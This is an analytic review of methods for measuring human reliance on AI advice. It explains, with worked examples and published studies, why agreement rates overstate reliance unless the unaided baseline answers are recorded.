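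When a question has more than two possible answers, AI advice can move a person from one wrong answer to another, and some measures of reliance leave this out. Participants in the study by von Felten and colleagues decided whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Suppose a patient has a cold, a participant first says influenza, the AI says dengue and the participant switches to dengue. The switch rate includes this change, but relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, as Schemmer and colleagues define them, do not, because the first answer and the advice were both wrong.

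### How often people follow the AI and how well they choose

Ana may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or she may follow it in the wrong cases. Her scores mix these two problems, which a hospital might want to fix in different ways. Statistical decision theory can separate them. It defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which is the switch rate, and treats the person's skill at choosing when to take it as a separate quantity.

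The calculation compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same two answers to choose from. For Ana's ten cases, the best possible result is nine right answers, because both her answer and the AI's were wrong in case 5. To get nine, she would have to switch to the AI's answer only in cases 6, 7 and 8. That is three switches out of five, the same number she made. Her two avoidable errors therefore came from choosing the wrong cases, not from following the AI too often or too seldom.

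Suppose a third radiologist, Cleo, starts with the same first answers, always switches, and also finishes with seven right. An ideal decision-maker who had to switch every time would get seven too, so Cleo's whole loss comes from switching too often. Reminding Cleo that the AI makes mistakes might help, but Ana needs to learn which of the AI's answers to doubt.

This example is unfair to both of them, because it judges their choices by the true answers, which they could not see. The full definition uses a rational decision-maker who knows only how likely each answer is to be right, given what the case shows. Suppose the AI is right about faint lines 80% of the time when it disagrees with Ana. She should take its answer in those cases, and she will be wrong in one out of five. Relative self-reliance counts each of those errors against her, even though following the AI was the best policy available.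 The decision-theoretic definition does not, so it seems clearly better on this point, although estimating the probabilities takes far more data than ten cases.

The definition assumes that the person's own prediction is known, because it divides the task into making a prediction and then choosing between that prediction and the AI's. If Ana had seen the advice along with the X-ray and never formed her own view, she would not have had two predictions to choose between. The definition also assumes that she picks one of the two answers, so it does not yet cover numerical estimates that fall between them.

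### Counting the decisions that the AI changed

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, start from the consequences of using an AI. A standard table of diagnostic results has four cells: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Their "counterfactual outcomes matrix" divides each cell in two by whether the person would have made the same decision without the AI. A "counterfactual false negative", for example, is a cancer that a clinician missed with the AI and would have found without it.

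They illustrate the matrix with invented probabilities for cancer screening. For 1,000 patients, these come to:

| | Right either way | Right only with the AI | Wrong only with the AI | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (200 patients) | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| No cancer (800 patients) | 550 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

Clinicians in this example get 765 patients right alone and 800 with the AI. Comparing accuracy before and after would show only the net gain of 35, but the AI changes 195 decisions, 115 for the better and 80 for the worse.

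Lehner and Yeo think the 80 matter out of proportion to their number, because people notice and punish errors an AI introduces. They cite Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi service. Its cars had a better safety record than human-driven taxis, but in October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked the person into its path. Lehner and Yeo argue that a human driver would not have done that. California withdrew the company's licence. In their screening example, they suppose that a review would uncover 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of those found because of it. With the costs they assign, a hospital would be slightly better off without the AI, even though its patients would be better off with it.

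Unlike the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, the matrix covers every case, including those where the person and the AI agree from the start. Of Ana's ten decisions, the AI changed two for the better (6 and 7) and one for the worse (9), and left seven as they were. But the matrix doesn't record the advice itself, so cases 5 and 8 both count as "wrong either way", although the AI made the same mistake as Ana in case 5 and gave the correct answer in case 8. The matrix therefore shows what the AI changed but is not much help in judging whether Ana should have listened to it more.

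Filling in the table requires both the unaided and the aided decision for each case. Where clinicians see the AI's output first, Lehner and Yeo suggest using different clinicians for the aided and unaided readings, which gives the table's totals but not its cells. In the example, clinicians find 145 cancers alone and 160 with the AI. Those totals would be the same whether the AI led them to find 15 more and miss none, or to find 25 more and miss 10 they would have found alone.

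## How often published studies treat agreement as reliance

A study treats agreement as reliance if it counts the decisions that match the AI's advice and takes that count to show how much people depended on the AI. Reviewers can fairly easily tally the studies that count matching decisions, because papers state which measures they use. It is harder to tally the studies that take the count to show dependence, because papers using the same measure can draw different conclusions from it, some modest and some unjustified.

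### Counts from reviews of the literature

Raees and Papangelis searched Scopus and the ACM Digital Library for studies published since 2018. They narrowed 729 results to 22 studies and grouped them by the concept of appropriate reliance each used. Ten split agreement by whether the AI was right, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used that of Cabitza and colleagues, which also takes first answers into account. The counts of individual measures and designs overlap, because many studies used more than one.

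| Measure or design | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 5 |
| Sequential design | 20 |
| Concurrent design | 4 |

Just under half of the studies in this sample ignore the unaided answer, but the share among all studies could be different. Raees and Papangelis wanted studies that measured whether reliance was appropriate, so they excluded any that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. That rule excluded every paper that reported only an agreement rate and called it reliance. If they excluded 20 papers under this rule, the number resting on an agreement rate alone could range from none, if all 20 measured only switching, to 20 of the combined 42, if all 20 measured only agreement.

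The eight studies that reported an agreement rate are not the ones to worry about, because they also compared people's first and final answers. Raees and Papangelis list seven of them as also using the switch rate. The eighth, by Cabitza and colleagues, compared the answers in other ways.

The 13 studies that reported over-reliance are more likely to have treated agreement as reliance. For nine of them, the list shows no switch rate, relative reliance score or measure of accuracy after an initial disagreement. Yet Raees and Papangelis classify seven of those nine as multi-stage, meaning that participants answered before seeing the advice in at least part of the study.

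This is possible because researchers can record first answers without using them. In the worked example, the radiologist Ana's over-reliance rate of 2/3 was calculated without her first answers, although all ten had been recorded.

The count of seven is probably too high, though. It includes Buçinca and colleagues, who required a first answer in only one of their interfaces. It also includes Vasconcelos and colleagues, who showed participants the advice before they gave their own answers, according to *Supplementary Material*, a supplement to Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann's (2024) classification of reliance experiments.

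The 13 studies may not all have measured the same thing, either. In their main text, Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as agreeing with wrong advice. The formula in their appendix instead counts how often the advice led people to change a right answer to a wrong one, and divides that by how often they initially disagreed with the advice. Ana made one such change in five initial disagreements, so her over-reliance is 20% by the formula, compared with 67% by the description in the main text.

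Schaschek and colleagues classified 55 experiments by when the advice arrived. It came "before manifestation" in 26, "after manifestation" in 29 and during it in one, with one experiment counted in two categories. "Manifestation" seems to mean the participant's own first answer. If so, nearly half of these experiments recorded no first answer before the advice, so a switch rate can't be calculated for them. Concurrent designs make up a much smaller share of Raees and Papangelis's sample (4 of 22), probably because several of the measures that qualified a study for that sample require a first answer.

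The number of experiments that treat agreement as reliance could be higher or lower than 26. Some of the 26 may have compared participants with a group working without AI, or asked people how much they relied on it. Some of the other 29 may have collected first answers but reported only agreement.

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 71 empirical articles published up to the end of 2023, shows how easily researchers infer reliance from agreement. Its introduction says that if a user follows AI advice, "we can infer that the user relies on that advice". It later reports the opposing view, that when the user's decision matches the AI's, nobody can tell reliance from coincidence, and it describes "major disagreements" in the field.

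Eckhardt and colleagues also searched only for "reliance" and related words such as "overreliance". They excluded terms such as "trusting behavior" because they reasoned that researchers who choose other words often mean something else. That is reasonable for a survey of how people use the word "reliance", but a share calculated from such a sample could leave out studies that count agreement and call it trust, as Yin and colleagues did.

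In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write that researchers often treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's output. Ibrahim and colleagues do not count the studies that do this, but they call it an approximation because it does not separate people who already held the AI's view from people who relied on it. They cite four papers as examples of agreement measures and four as examples of the switch rate. Two papers, by Yin and colleagues and by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, are on both lists, so even a complete list of papers that measure agreement would include some that also check agreement against people's first answers.

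These counts suggest that measures without an unaided answer are common, though they do not yield a field-wide share. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's sample took the view that needs no unaided answer, even though the selection favoured careful measurement. The counts do not show whether those studies' conclusions went too far.

### Agreement measures under other names

A reader can't always recognise an agreement measure by its name. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed twelve measures from earlier research and found that four capture only agreement: the agreement fraction, the "reliance rate", "failure detection" and Brachman and colleagues' measure of "appropriate reliance". None of the four uses the person's first answer, so Campagner and colleagues argue that none can show whether the AI affected anyone's judgement.

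As an example, the table shows Ana's score on each measure for her ten X-rays, first for her final answers and then for the answers she gave before seeing the advice.

| Measure | Calculation | Final answers | First answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Matches with the AI ÷ all cases | 80% | 50% |
| Reliance rate | Matches with the AI ÷ a set number of consecutive cases (here, all ten) | 80% | 50% |
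| Failure detection | Share of wrong advice she disagrees with ÷ share of right advice she disagrees with | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Appropriate reliance | Matches with right advice ÷ all right advice | 86% | 57% |

With the software switched off, Ana would still have an "appropriate reliance" of 57%. She would also score 1.6 on "failure detection", where a score above 1 means that she disagrees with wrong advice more often than with right advice, so she would seem to be detecting failures in output she had never seen.

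Brachman and colleagues also measure "inappropriate reliance", the share of wrong advice that people agree with. Other researchers call this the over-reliance rate. Another of the twelve measures is also called "appropriate reliance", but according to Campagner and colleagues it divides the number of correct switches by the total number of cases. Ana switched correctly in cases 6 and 7, so her score on this version is 20% instead of 86%.

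The audit covers measures, not papers, so it cannot show how often researchers use the four agreement measures or misread them. But Campagner and colleagues say that researchers have used these measures extensively, often to quantify trust and reliance.

Their own framework distinguishes agreement from reliance well. It puts the percentage of agreement under agreement and changes of mind under reliance. A third heading, influence, includes an index that compares people's agreement with the AI before and after they see its advice. A reader can therefore see when agreement is high but influence is small.

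Even so, the framework describes its "deference strength" measure as another name for the switch fraction, although the two are calculated differently. Deference strength divides switches by all recommendations, whereas the switch fraction divides them by initial disagreements. Ana's three switches give her a deference strength of 30% and a switch fraction of 60%.

### What individual papers recorded and concluded

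*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a careful study can learn without recording participants' answers before they see the AI's advice. Some of its wording, however, goes further than its data. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Some also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half the participants also received written explanations.

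Each participant judged 16 cars, and the researchers recorded one decision per car. They chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them, whether or not its two separate verdicts agreed. Participants therefore couldn't use agreement between the verdicts to judge whether the overall verdict was right.

The paper's main measure is "appropriate reliance", which it defines as whether the final decision was correct. This third meaning of the term is simply accuracy, and Ana would score 70% on it. A participant who never looked at the AI's verdict and judged 10 of the 16 cars correctly would score 62.5%, slightly above the average for participants who saw only the overall verdict.

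Mishra and colleagues also looked at how often participants agreed with right and wrong advice. The percentages below compare the simplest display with the fullest.

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Agreed with any advice | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

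Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller display made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Showing the separate verdicts had an effect only when the verdicts agreed with each other. It then raised people's agreement with right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and with wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. The researchers call visible agreement between the verdicts a "persuasive cue".

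This conclusion is well supported for the difference between displays. The researchers assigned participants to displays at random and drew the cars from one pool, so differences in unaided answers probably don't explain the rise. They also split the results by whether the AI was right, which kept them from mistaking the gain in accuracy for better judgement. However, we cannot tell from the data how much of the original 64.9% came from the AI.

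The paper is less careful about disagreement. It calls every decision that differs from the advice an "override", though some participants may have judged the photographs without considering the AI's advice. It also says that overriding was more than twice as likely to introduce a human error as to correct an AI error. Participants disagreed with right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and with wrong advice in 9.7%, but right advice was three times as common. They disagreed with about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, which makes them look more discerning than the paper's comparison suggests.

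Mishra and colleagues also say that following the AI more often helped because the AI was more likely to be right than the average participant. No group worked without the AI, so they could compare its accuracy only with that of people who had seen its advice. Their claim is probably still correct, because people who could beat a 75% accurate AI on their own would be unlikely to drop to 62% when shown its advice.

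In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave 249 people logic questions and examined whether those who overestimated their own performance made less use of the AI. They found that such people tended to under-rely on it. The paper rightly reports both agreement and switching, because its question would be hard to answer from agreement alone.

Overestimation was especially marked among the weakest performers, whose agreement rates could be misleading. If the AI is usually right, people who are poor at logic will match it less often on their first attempt. Their final agreement could then be lower even if they accepted contradictory advice as often as everyone else. Suppose the AI's answer matches the first answers of strong reasoners in 70% of cases and those of weak reasoners in 40%, and both groups switch to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements, a switch rate of 50%.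 The strong reasoners end up agreeing with the AI in 85% of cases and the weak ones in 70%. Reporting the switch rate alongside the agreement rate lets readers check whether lower agreement reflects less willingness to take advice.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chat system built on a large language model with a graphical interface for supporting decisions in industrial tasks. It measures "intended reliance", which is how willing participants said they were to rely on the system for later decisions, rather than how often they agreed with its advice. This avoids mistaking coincidental agreement for reliance, but what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do. The result is closer to research on trust than to research on behaviour.

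Agreement is also harder to define for chat systems. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model may argue for both options, or recommend one while hedging, so there may be no single answer for the user to match. For writing and coding, they suggest measuring how much of the model's output people adopt, or how much a user's final text differs from their own draft. The second measure preserves some record of what the person produced before the model contributed, provided the draft came first.

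## How much agreement arises without any influence

Some simple algebra shows how much the missing unaided answers matter, and several studies make it possible to put numbers on the problem.

### Two sources of agreement

Let *A* be the agreement rate, *p* the baseline agreement and *s* the switch rate. Suppose that people whose unaided answer already matches the advice always keep it. These cases contribute *p* to the agreement rate. In the other 1 − *p* of cases the person starts with a different answer, and adopts the advice in a share *s* of them. Adding the two sources gives

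*A* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

Ana, the radiologist in the worked example, initially agreed with the AI in half of her ten cases and switched to its answer in 60% of the rest. Her agreement rate is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, as before.

Anyone who knows both *A* and *p* can rearrange the equation to find the switch rate, and can also work out how much of the agreement comes from switching:

*s* = (*A* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

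share of agreement due to switching = (1 − *p*)*s* ÷ *A*.

Someone who knows only *A* can do neither. The table shows what a 90% agreement rate would mean at different levels of baseline agreement.

| Baseline agreement (*p*) | Switch rate (*s*) | Share of agreement due to switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.33 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 44% |

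People who agree with an AI 90% of the time may never switch to its answer when they initially disagree, or they may switch in four out of five of those cases. Even if they switch that often, most of the matches would have happened without the advice. A rough estimate of *p*, the agreement expected without advice, doesn't help much, at least when *p* is close to the observed agreement, *A*. If a hospital with 90% agreement estimates *p* at 85% when it is really 80%, it will calculate a switch rate of one third when the true rate is one half.

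A low agreement rate is more informative because it limits how often someone can be switching to the AI's answer. In the equation, *s* can't be larger than *A*, because *A* − *s* equals *p*(1 − *s*), which can't be negative. Someone who agrees with the AI in 30% of cases therefore switches in at most 30% of disagreements, whatever the baseline. A high agreement rate doesn't imply any minimum rate of switching.

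All this assumes that people who already agree with the AI keep their answers. *Beyond AI advice* makes the same assumption in its model of how people take advice. The assumption is usually close to true. In the study mentioned earlier, people abandoned an answer that the AI shared in only 6 of 375 cases. If they do so in a share *d* of such cases, the equation becomes *A* = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*s*, and the simpler version underestimates switching. The equation also assumes that every case has an unaided answer, as does the definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

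### Baseline agreement between two accurate judges

A person and an AI will often agree just because both are good at the task. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let *h* now stand for the probability that the person, working alone, is right, and *q* for the probability that the AI is right. Suppose also that the two are independent, meaning that knowing whether one is right tells us nothing about whether the other is. They are both right with probability *hq* and both wrong with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*). If both are wrong they must have given the same answer, since there is only one wrong answer to give. So

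*p* = *hq* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*).

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this formula to calculate how often people and image classifiers would be right or wrong together by chance. On ordinary photographs, people and classifiers were each right about 96% of the time, so the formula gives 92%. A person given one of these classifiers as an aid could therefore match it on 92% of photographs without looking at its answers.

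Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) needed the formula because the cost of the procedure they propose in *The hybrid confirmation tree* depends on how often an unaided person and an AI disagree. In this procedure, the person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

*Beyond AI advice*, by four of the same researchers, compares the procedure with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. It uses ten data sets from earlier studies, with 1,229 people, 3,220 cases and about 41,800 choices. In each data set, the tie-break rate is how often unaided answers differed from the AI's, and subtracting it from 100% gives the baseline agreement.

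| Task | People | AI accuracy | Baseline agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy lesions (experts) | 10 | 79% | 80% |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 91 | 84% | 78% |
| Colonoscopy lesions (non-experts) | 11 | 79% | 75% |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 92 | 84% | 70% |
| Skin cancer (first study) | 109 | 80% | 67% |
| Skin cancer (second study) | 20 | 83% | 65% |
| Criminal rearrest | 271 | 67% | 62% |
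| Deepfake videos | 304 | 78% | 58% |
| News headlines, true or false | 241 | 52% | 52% |
| Hotel reviews, genuine or deceptive | 80 | 87% | 51% |

The formula closely predicts agreement on two tasks for which the researchers also give people's unaided accuracy. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so the formula predicts agreement of 0.88 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.16, or 76%. The observed agreement was 78%. On the hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and both the predicted and observed agreement were 51%.

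The most accurate AI in the table has the lowest baseline agreement because people's own accuracy on the hotel reviews was barely better than chance. Someone who answers by flipping a coin will agree with any AI about half the time, however accurate the AI is. On the headlines, it was the AI that was close to chance, with an accuracy of 52%, so the formula predicts agreement of between 50% and 52% for anyone who does at least as well as chance. Baseline agreement is high only when both parties are good at the task, or both are bad at it in the same way.

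### Easy cases and shared mistakes

The formula fails for the colonoscopy lesions. The data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 video clips, each showing one growth in the bowel, and judged whether it was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. At least two weeks after each batch, they watched the same clips again with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. Without the AI, they were right 76.8% of the time, and the AI was right 79.3% of the time, if "uncertain" counts as an error. If their judgments were independent of the AI's, they would agree with it on about 66% of the clips. The actual agreement, shown in the table above, was 80% for the experts and 75% for the non-experts.

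A perfect endoscopist would agree with the AI only when the AI was right, which was 79% of the time. The experts agreed with it 80% of the time, which skill alone can't explain. They must have made some of the same mistakes as the AI.

The most likely reason is that some lesions are easy for everybody and others are hard for everybody. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) describes a simple model of this. This simple model splits cases into hard ones, which raise everyone's failure rate, and easy ones, which lower it by enough to keep the overall rate the same. The paper uses it to try to explain why the outcomes of different AI models are more alike than they would be if the models failed independently, but the reasoning applies equally well to a person and an AI.

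Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right on 80 X-rays out of 100. If all the X-rays are equally difficult, the formula predicts agreement of 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. Now suppose that 50 of them show obvious breaks or obviously healthy bones, and both always get these right. On the other 50, each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Their overall accuracy is still 80%, but they now agree on all 50 easy X-rays and, on average, 26 of the hard ones (0.36 + 0.16, or 52%), for a total of 76 out of 100.

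| | X-rays | Accuracy of each | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| Hard | 50 | 60% | 26 of 50 |
| All | 100 | 80% | 76 of 100 |

In general, if the two are independent on each single case but the difficulty varies between cases,

*p* = *hq* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*) + 2*C*,

where *h* and *q* are now average accuracies and *C* is the covariance between the person's chance of being right and the AI's. Covariance is positive when the two chances tend to rise and fall together from case to case. In the example it is 0.04, which accounts for the extra eight points. If the AI were strongest on the very X-rays that people find hardest, *C* would be negative and they would agree less often than the original formula predicts.

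Accuracy alone doesn't determine how often a person and an AI would agree without any influence. If both are 80% accurate, they agree on every case when they make the same mistakes, but on only 60% of cases when they never make a mistake on the same case.

Researchers measure where a pair falls in this range with a version of Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected from the accuracies) ÷ (1 − agreement expected from the accuracies).

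A kappa of 0 means a person and a machine agree exactly as often as they would if their judgments were independent, and 1 means they always agree. Berger and colleagues calculated kappa for six data sets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasting, and found that people and machines agreed more than their accuracies predicted. In five of the six, people resembled one another more than they resembled the machine.

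How far kappa rises above zero depends on the task and the AI. Geirhos and colleagues found values close to zero when people and classifiers sorted line drawings, or pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark that tests vision models on images unlike those they were trained on, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 as a sign that people and machines still behave quite differently. That is a fair reading for a study of whether machines see as people do, but even these values complicate measuring reliance because they raise the agreement expected without any influence. On a two-answer task where both sides are 80% accurate, a kappa of 0.15 would raise baseline agreement from 68% to 73%, and a kappa of 0.45 would raise it to 82%.

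Putting the accuracy of people and the AI into the independence formula will usually give a baseline that is too low and a switch rate that is too high. For example, if a hospital observes 90% agreement and staff and the AI are each 80% accurate, the formula implies that staff switch in 69% of disagreements. If the kappa between the AI's answers and those staff would give without its advice is 0.45, they switch in only 43%.

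### How strongly a match counts as evidence

Agreement is still some evidence that a person followed the advice. Someone who always follows the advice agrees with it every time, while someone who ignores it agrees with probability *p*. The follower is therefore 1/*p* times as likely to agree, and this likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is.

When *p* is 0.9, the ratio is about 1.1, so a match barely favours one explanation over the other. A manager who thinks an employee is equally likely to always follow the AI or always ignore it should raise the probability of the first from 50% to 53% after seeing one match. If a person is sorting images into 16 categories, and the images are so noisy that the person could only guess without help, then *p* is 1/16, the ratio is 16, and one match raises the same probability from 50% to 94%.

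Several matches are stronger evidence than one, because the ratios multiply if the cases are independent. But their product grows slowly when *p* is high. At *p* = 0.9, it takes 27 matches in a row to provide as much evidence as a single match at *p* = 1/16.

Most people follow advice only some of the time. If *p* is the probability that someone would agree with the advice without being influenced by it, and *s* is the probability that they switch to it when they would otherwise disagree, they are 1 + *s*(1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to agree as someone who ignores the advice. For a person who switches half the time, this ratio is 1.06 when *p* is 0.9 and 8.5 when *p* is 1/16.

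A task with many possible answers can still have a high *p*. Having more answers makes lucky guesses rarer, which is why Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits, but people who know the answer aren't guessing. If a person and an AI each classify 90% of images correctly in a 16-category task, and do so independently, they are both right on 81% of the images, so the ratio is at most about 1.2.

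*p* also depends on the person and the case. If the software marks a bone that has snapped in two, any radiologist would have reported the fracture anyway, so the match is practically no evidence of reliance. If it marks a hairline crack that this radiologist would have reported only one time in twenty, *p* is 1/20 and the ratio is 20, but an agreement rate counts both matches equally.

### Agreement before and after advice in four clinical studies

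Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with sequential designs, so their data show how much agreement existed at the start.

In the MRI study, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in 120 knee scans with a simulated AI. In the ECG study, 21 medical professionals read 20 recordings of the heart's electrical activity and gave their final answer only after seeing the AI's diagnosis and a written explanation. Seven orthopaedists in the X-ray study looked for spinal fractures in 12 images. The endoscopy study was the largest, with 274 specialists and trainees each watching up to 90 short clips of the bowel.

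The researchers' main measure of influence is the "influence index", which is the change in chance-adjusted agreement with the AI from the first answers to the final answers. One suitable measure of this agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the amount one would expect from how often each answer occurs. For Ana's ten X-rays, alpha is 0.04 before the advice and 0.55 after it, so her influence index is 0.51.

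The table gives the published results, except for the baseline, which is the final agreement minus switches to the AI's answer plus the other changes. This assumes that those other changes were moves away from answers that matched the AI's.

| | Endoscopy | ECG | X-ray | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Final agreement | 81% | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| Decisions switched to the AI's answer | 7% | 10% | 19% | 3% |
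| Decisions changed in other ways | 1% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Implied baseline agreement | 75% | 69% | 58% | 71% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Final agreement with the AI was almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies, at 72% and 71%, but the orthopaedists had started at about 58% and the radiologists at about 71%. The advice seems to have brought the orthopaedists closer to the AI, while the radiologists ended up roughly where they began. A researcher who had recorded only final answers would have had no reason to think that the two groups treated the AI differently.

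The index for the X-ray study is 0.27, about twice the 14-percentage-point rise in agreement, because the index is adjusted for chance. When a question has two answers and both are common, chance agreement is around one half, and the adjustment divides the rise by the remaining half. So an index of 0.27 does not mean that the AI changed 27% of the decisions.

The index measures net movement, so it can be zero even when people change their minds. The radiologists changed about 6% of their answers, but the changes towards the AI and away from it cancelled out.

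In the X-ray data, about one in twelve of the orthopaedists' initial agreements ended in disagreement. If these cases are ignored, the initial and final agreement rates imply that 33% of initial disagreements switched to agreement, from (0.72 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42. The recorded switches give 45%, from 0.19 ÷ 0.42.

The exact numbers are imprecise because the sample is small. Seven readers and twelve images make only 84 decisions, so the 19% that switched to the AI's answer is about 16 decisions. With so few, the agreement rate alone has a margin of error of about ten points in each direction. The published 95% interval for the influence index among residents, from 0.30 to 0.35, looks far too narrow.

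Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports overall agreement of 72% in the X-ray study but 74% or more at each of the three levels of expertise, and an overall rate cannot be lower than the rate in every group. In the MRI study, the breakdown by expertise and type of AI support gives indices from 0.04 to 0.15, not zero. The AI seems to have had little influence on the radiologists and probably more on the orthopaedists. Even so, the comparison shows that two groups can end with nearly equal agreement after starting far apart.

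In the ECG study, people and the AI also tended to get the same questions wrong. The participants' first answers were right 56% of the time and the AI's 70%, so if the two sets of answers were independent, they would agree at most 52% of the time. The implied baseline agreement is 69%. The AI was simulated, so the researchers chose its mistakes, and a different choice could have produced a different baseline with the same accuracy.

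### How much switching adds on average

The ten data sets in *Beyond AI advice* allow a rough estimate over a wider range of tasks. On average, the person's unaided answer conflicted with correct advice in 21% of cases and with wrong advice in 13%. People adopted the advice in 34% of the first group and 20% of the second. Switching therefore added

0.21 × 0.34 + 0.13 × 0.20 ≈ 0.10,

or about ten percentage points. The two kinds of conflict together make up 34% of cases, so people and AI agreed beforehand in about 66%. Final agreement comes to roughly 76%, and switching accounts for about an eighth of it.

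The researchers do not report these last figures, which are calculated from rounded estimates. The inputs are averages across very different tasks, some of them inferred from control groups, and the calculation again assumes that people who already agree with the advice keep their answers. The true figure could easily be a tenth or a sixth instead of an eighth, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for switching to account for most of the agreement.

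People may often switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it, even if switching accounts for little of the overall agreement. In the study by Reverberi and colleagues, the endoscopists' first diagnosis was the opposite of the AI's in 1,524 cases, and the published figures imply that they switched to the AI's diagnosis in about 69% of them. They were especially likely to switch when the AI seemed confident. But because there were so few conflicts, these switches make up only about 12% of the 9,086 cases in which the endoscopists saw a definite diagnosis from the AI. Some of the endoscopists' switches may also have been unprompted changes of mind.

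Differences in the baseline distort comparisons between tasks, as they do between strong and weak reasoners. The averages above imply an overall switch rate of about 29%. If people switched at that rate in all ten data sets, they would end up agreeing with the AI on about 65% of the hotel reviews and 86% of the expert colonoscopy clips.

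## Whether splitting by AI correctness or comparing groups removes the problem

Researchers who don't record unaided answers can try to account for baseline agreement, the agreement that would have happened without the advice, in two ways. They can count agreement with wrong advice separately, since someone who repeats an AI's mistake seems to have followed it, but this helps less than it appears to. They can also compare groups that face the same cases, so that baseline agreement is the same in both, but this helps only if the groups' unaided answers would have been alike.

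### What the split measures when there are two answers

When a question has two possible answers, agreeing with correct advice is the same as answering correctly, and agreeing with wrong advice is the same as making a mistake. Splitting agreement by whether the AI was correct therefore gives people's accuracy on the cases the AI got right and their error rate on those it got wrong. Both rates could be calculated even if nobody had looked at the advice.

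*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports both versions of the figure. In the study, 121 participants each decided whether to lend money to 12 applicants, with help from an AI that was right about eight of them. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, some also saw the profit or loss it predicted for each option, and the rest also saw how much weight it gave to each fact about the loan.

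| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | "Over-reliance" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| With predicted profit or loss | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| With weights for each fact | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Each row adds up to 100% because the last column is just the error rate. No group worked without the AI, so the over-reliance figures could be mostly mistakes that participants would have made anyway.

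Jakubik and colleagues also conclude that participants could tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because on average they followed 82% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. But a participant with some skill at judging loans could produce almost the same figures without assessing the advice. Suppose she would judge two thirds of the loans correctly alone, whether or not the AI was right about them, and switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, chosen by tossing a coin. When the AI is right, she already agrees with it two thirds of the time and switches in half of the remaining cases, so she follows 83% of the right recommendations. When it is wrong, she already agrees one third of the time and switches in half of the remaining cases, so she follows 67% of the wrong ones. Her final accuracy is 67%, the same as it would have been without the AI.

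### The same over-reliance rate from different behaviour

Suppose a hospital collects 100 X-rays that its AI got wrong, and two radiologists, Dan and Eva, have read all of them with the AI's advice on screen. Without the advice, Dan would have made the same mistake as the AI on 50 of them, and he never switches to its answer. Eva would have made the same mistake on only 10, but she switches to the AI's wrong answer on 40 of the other 90.

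| | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 50 | 10 |
| Induced errors | 0 | 40 |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Switch rate | 0% | 44% |
| Errors left if the hospital turns the AI off | 50 | 10 |

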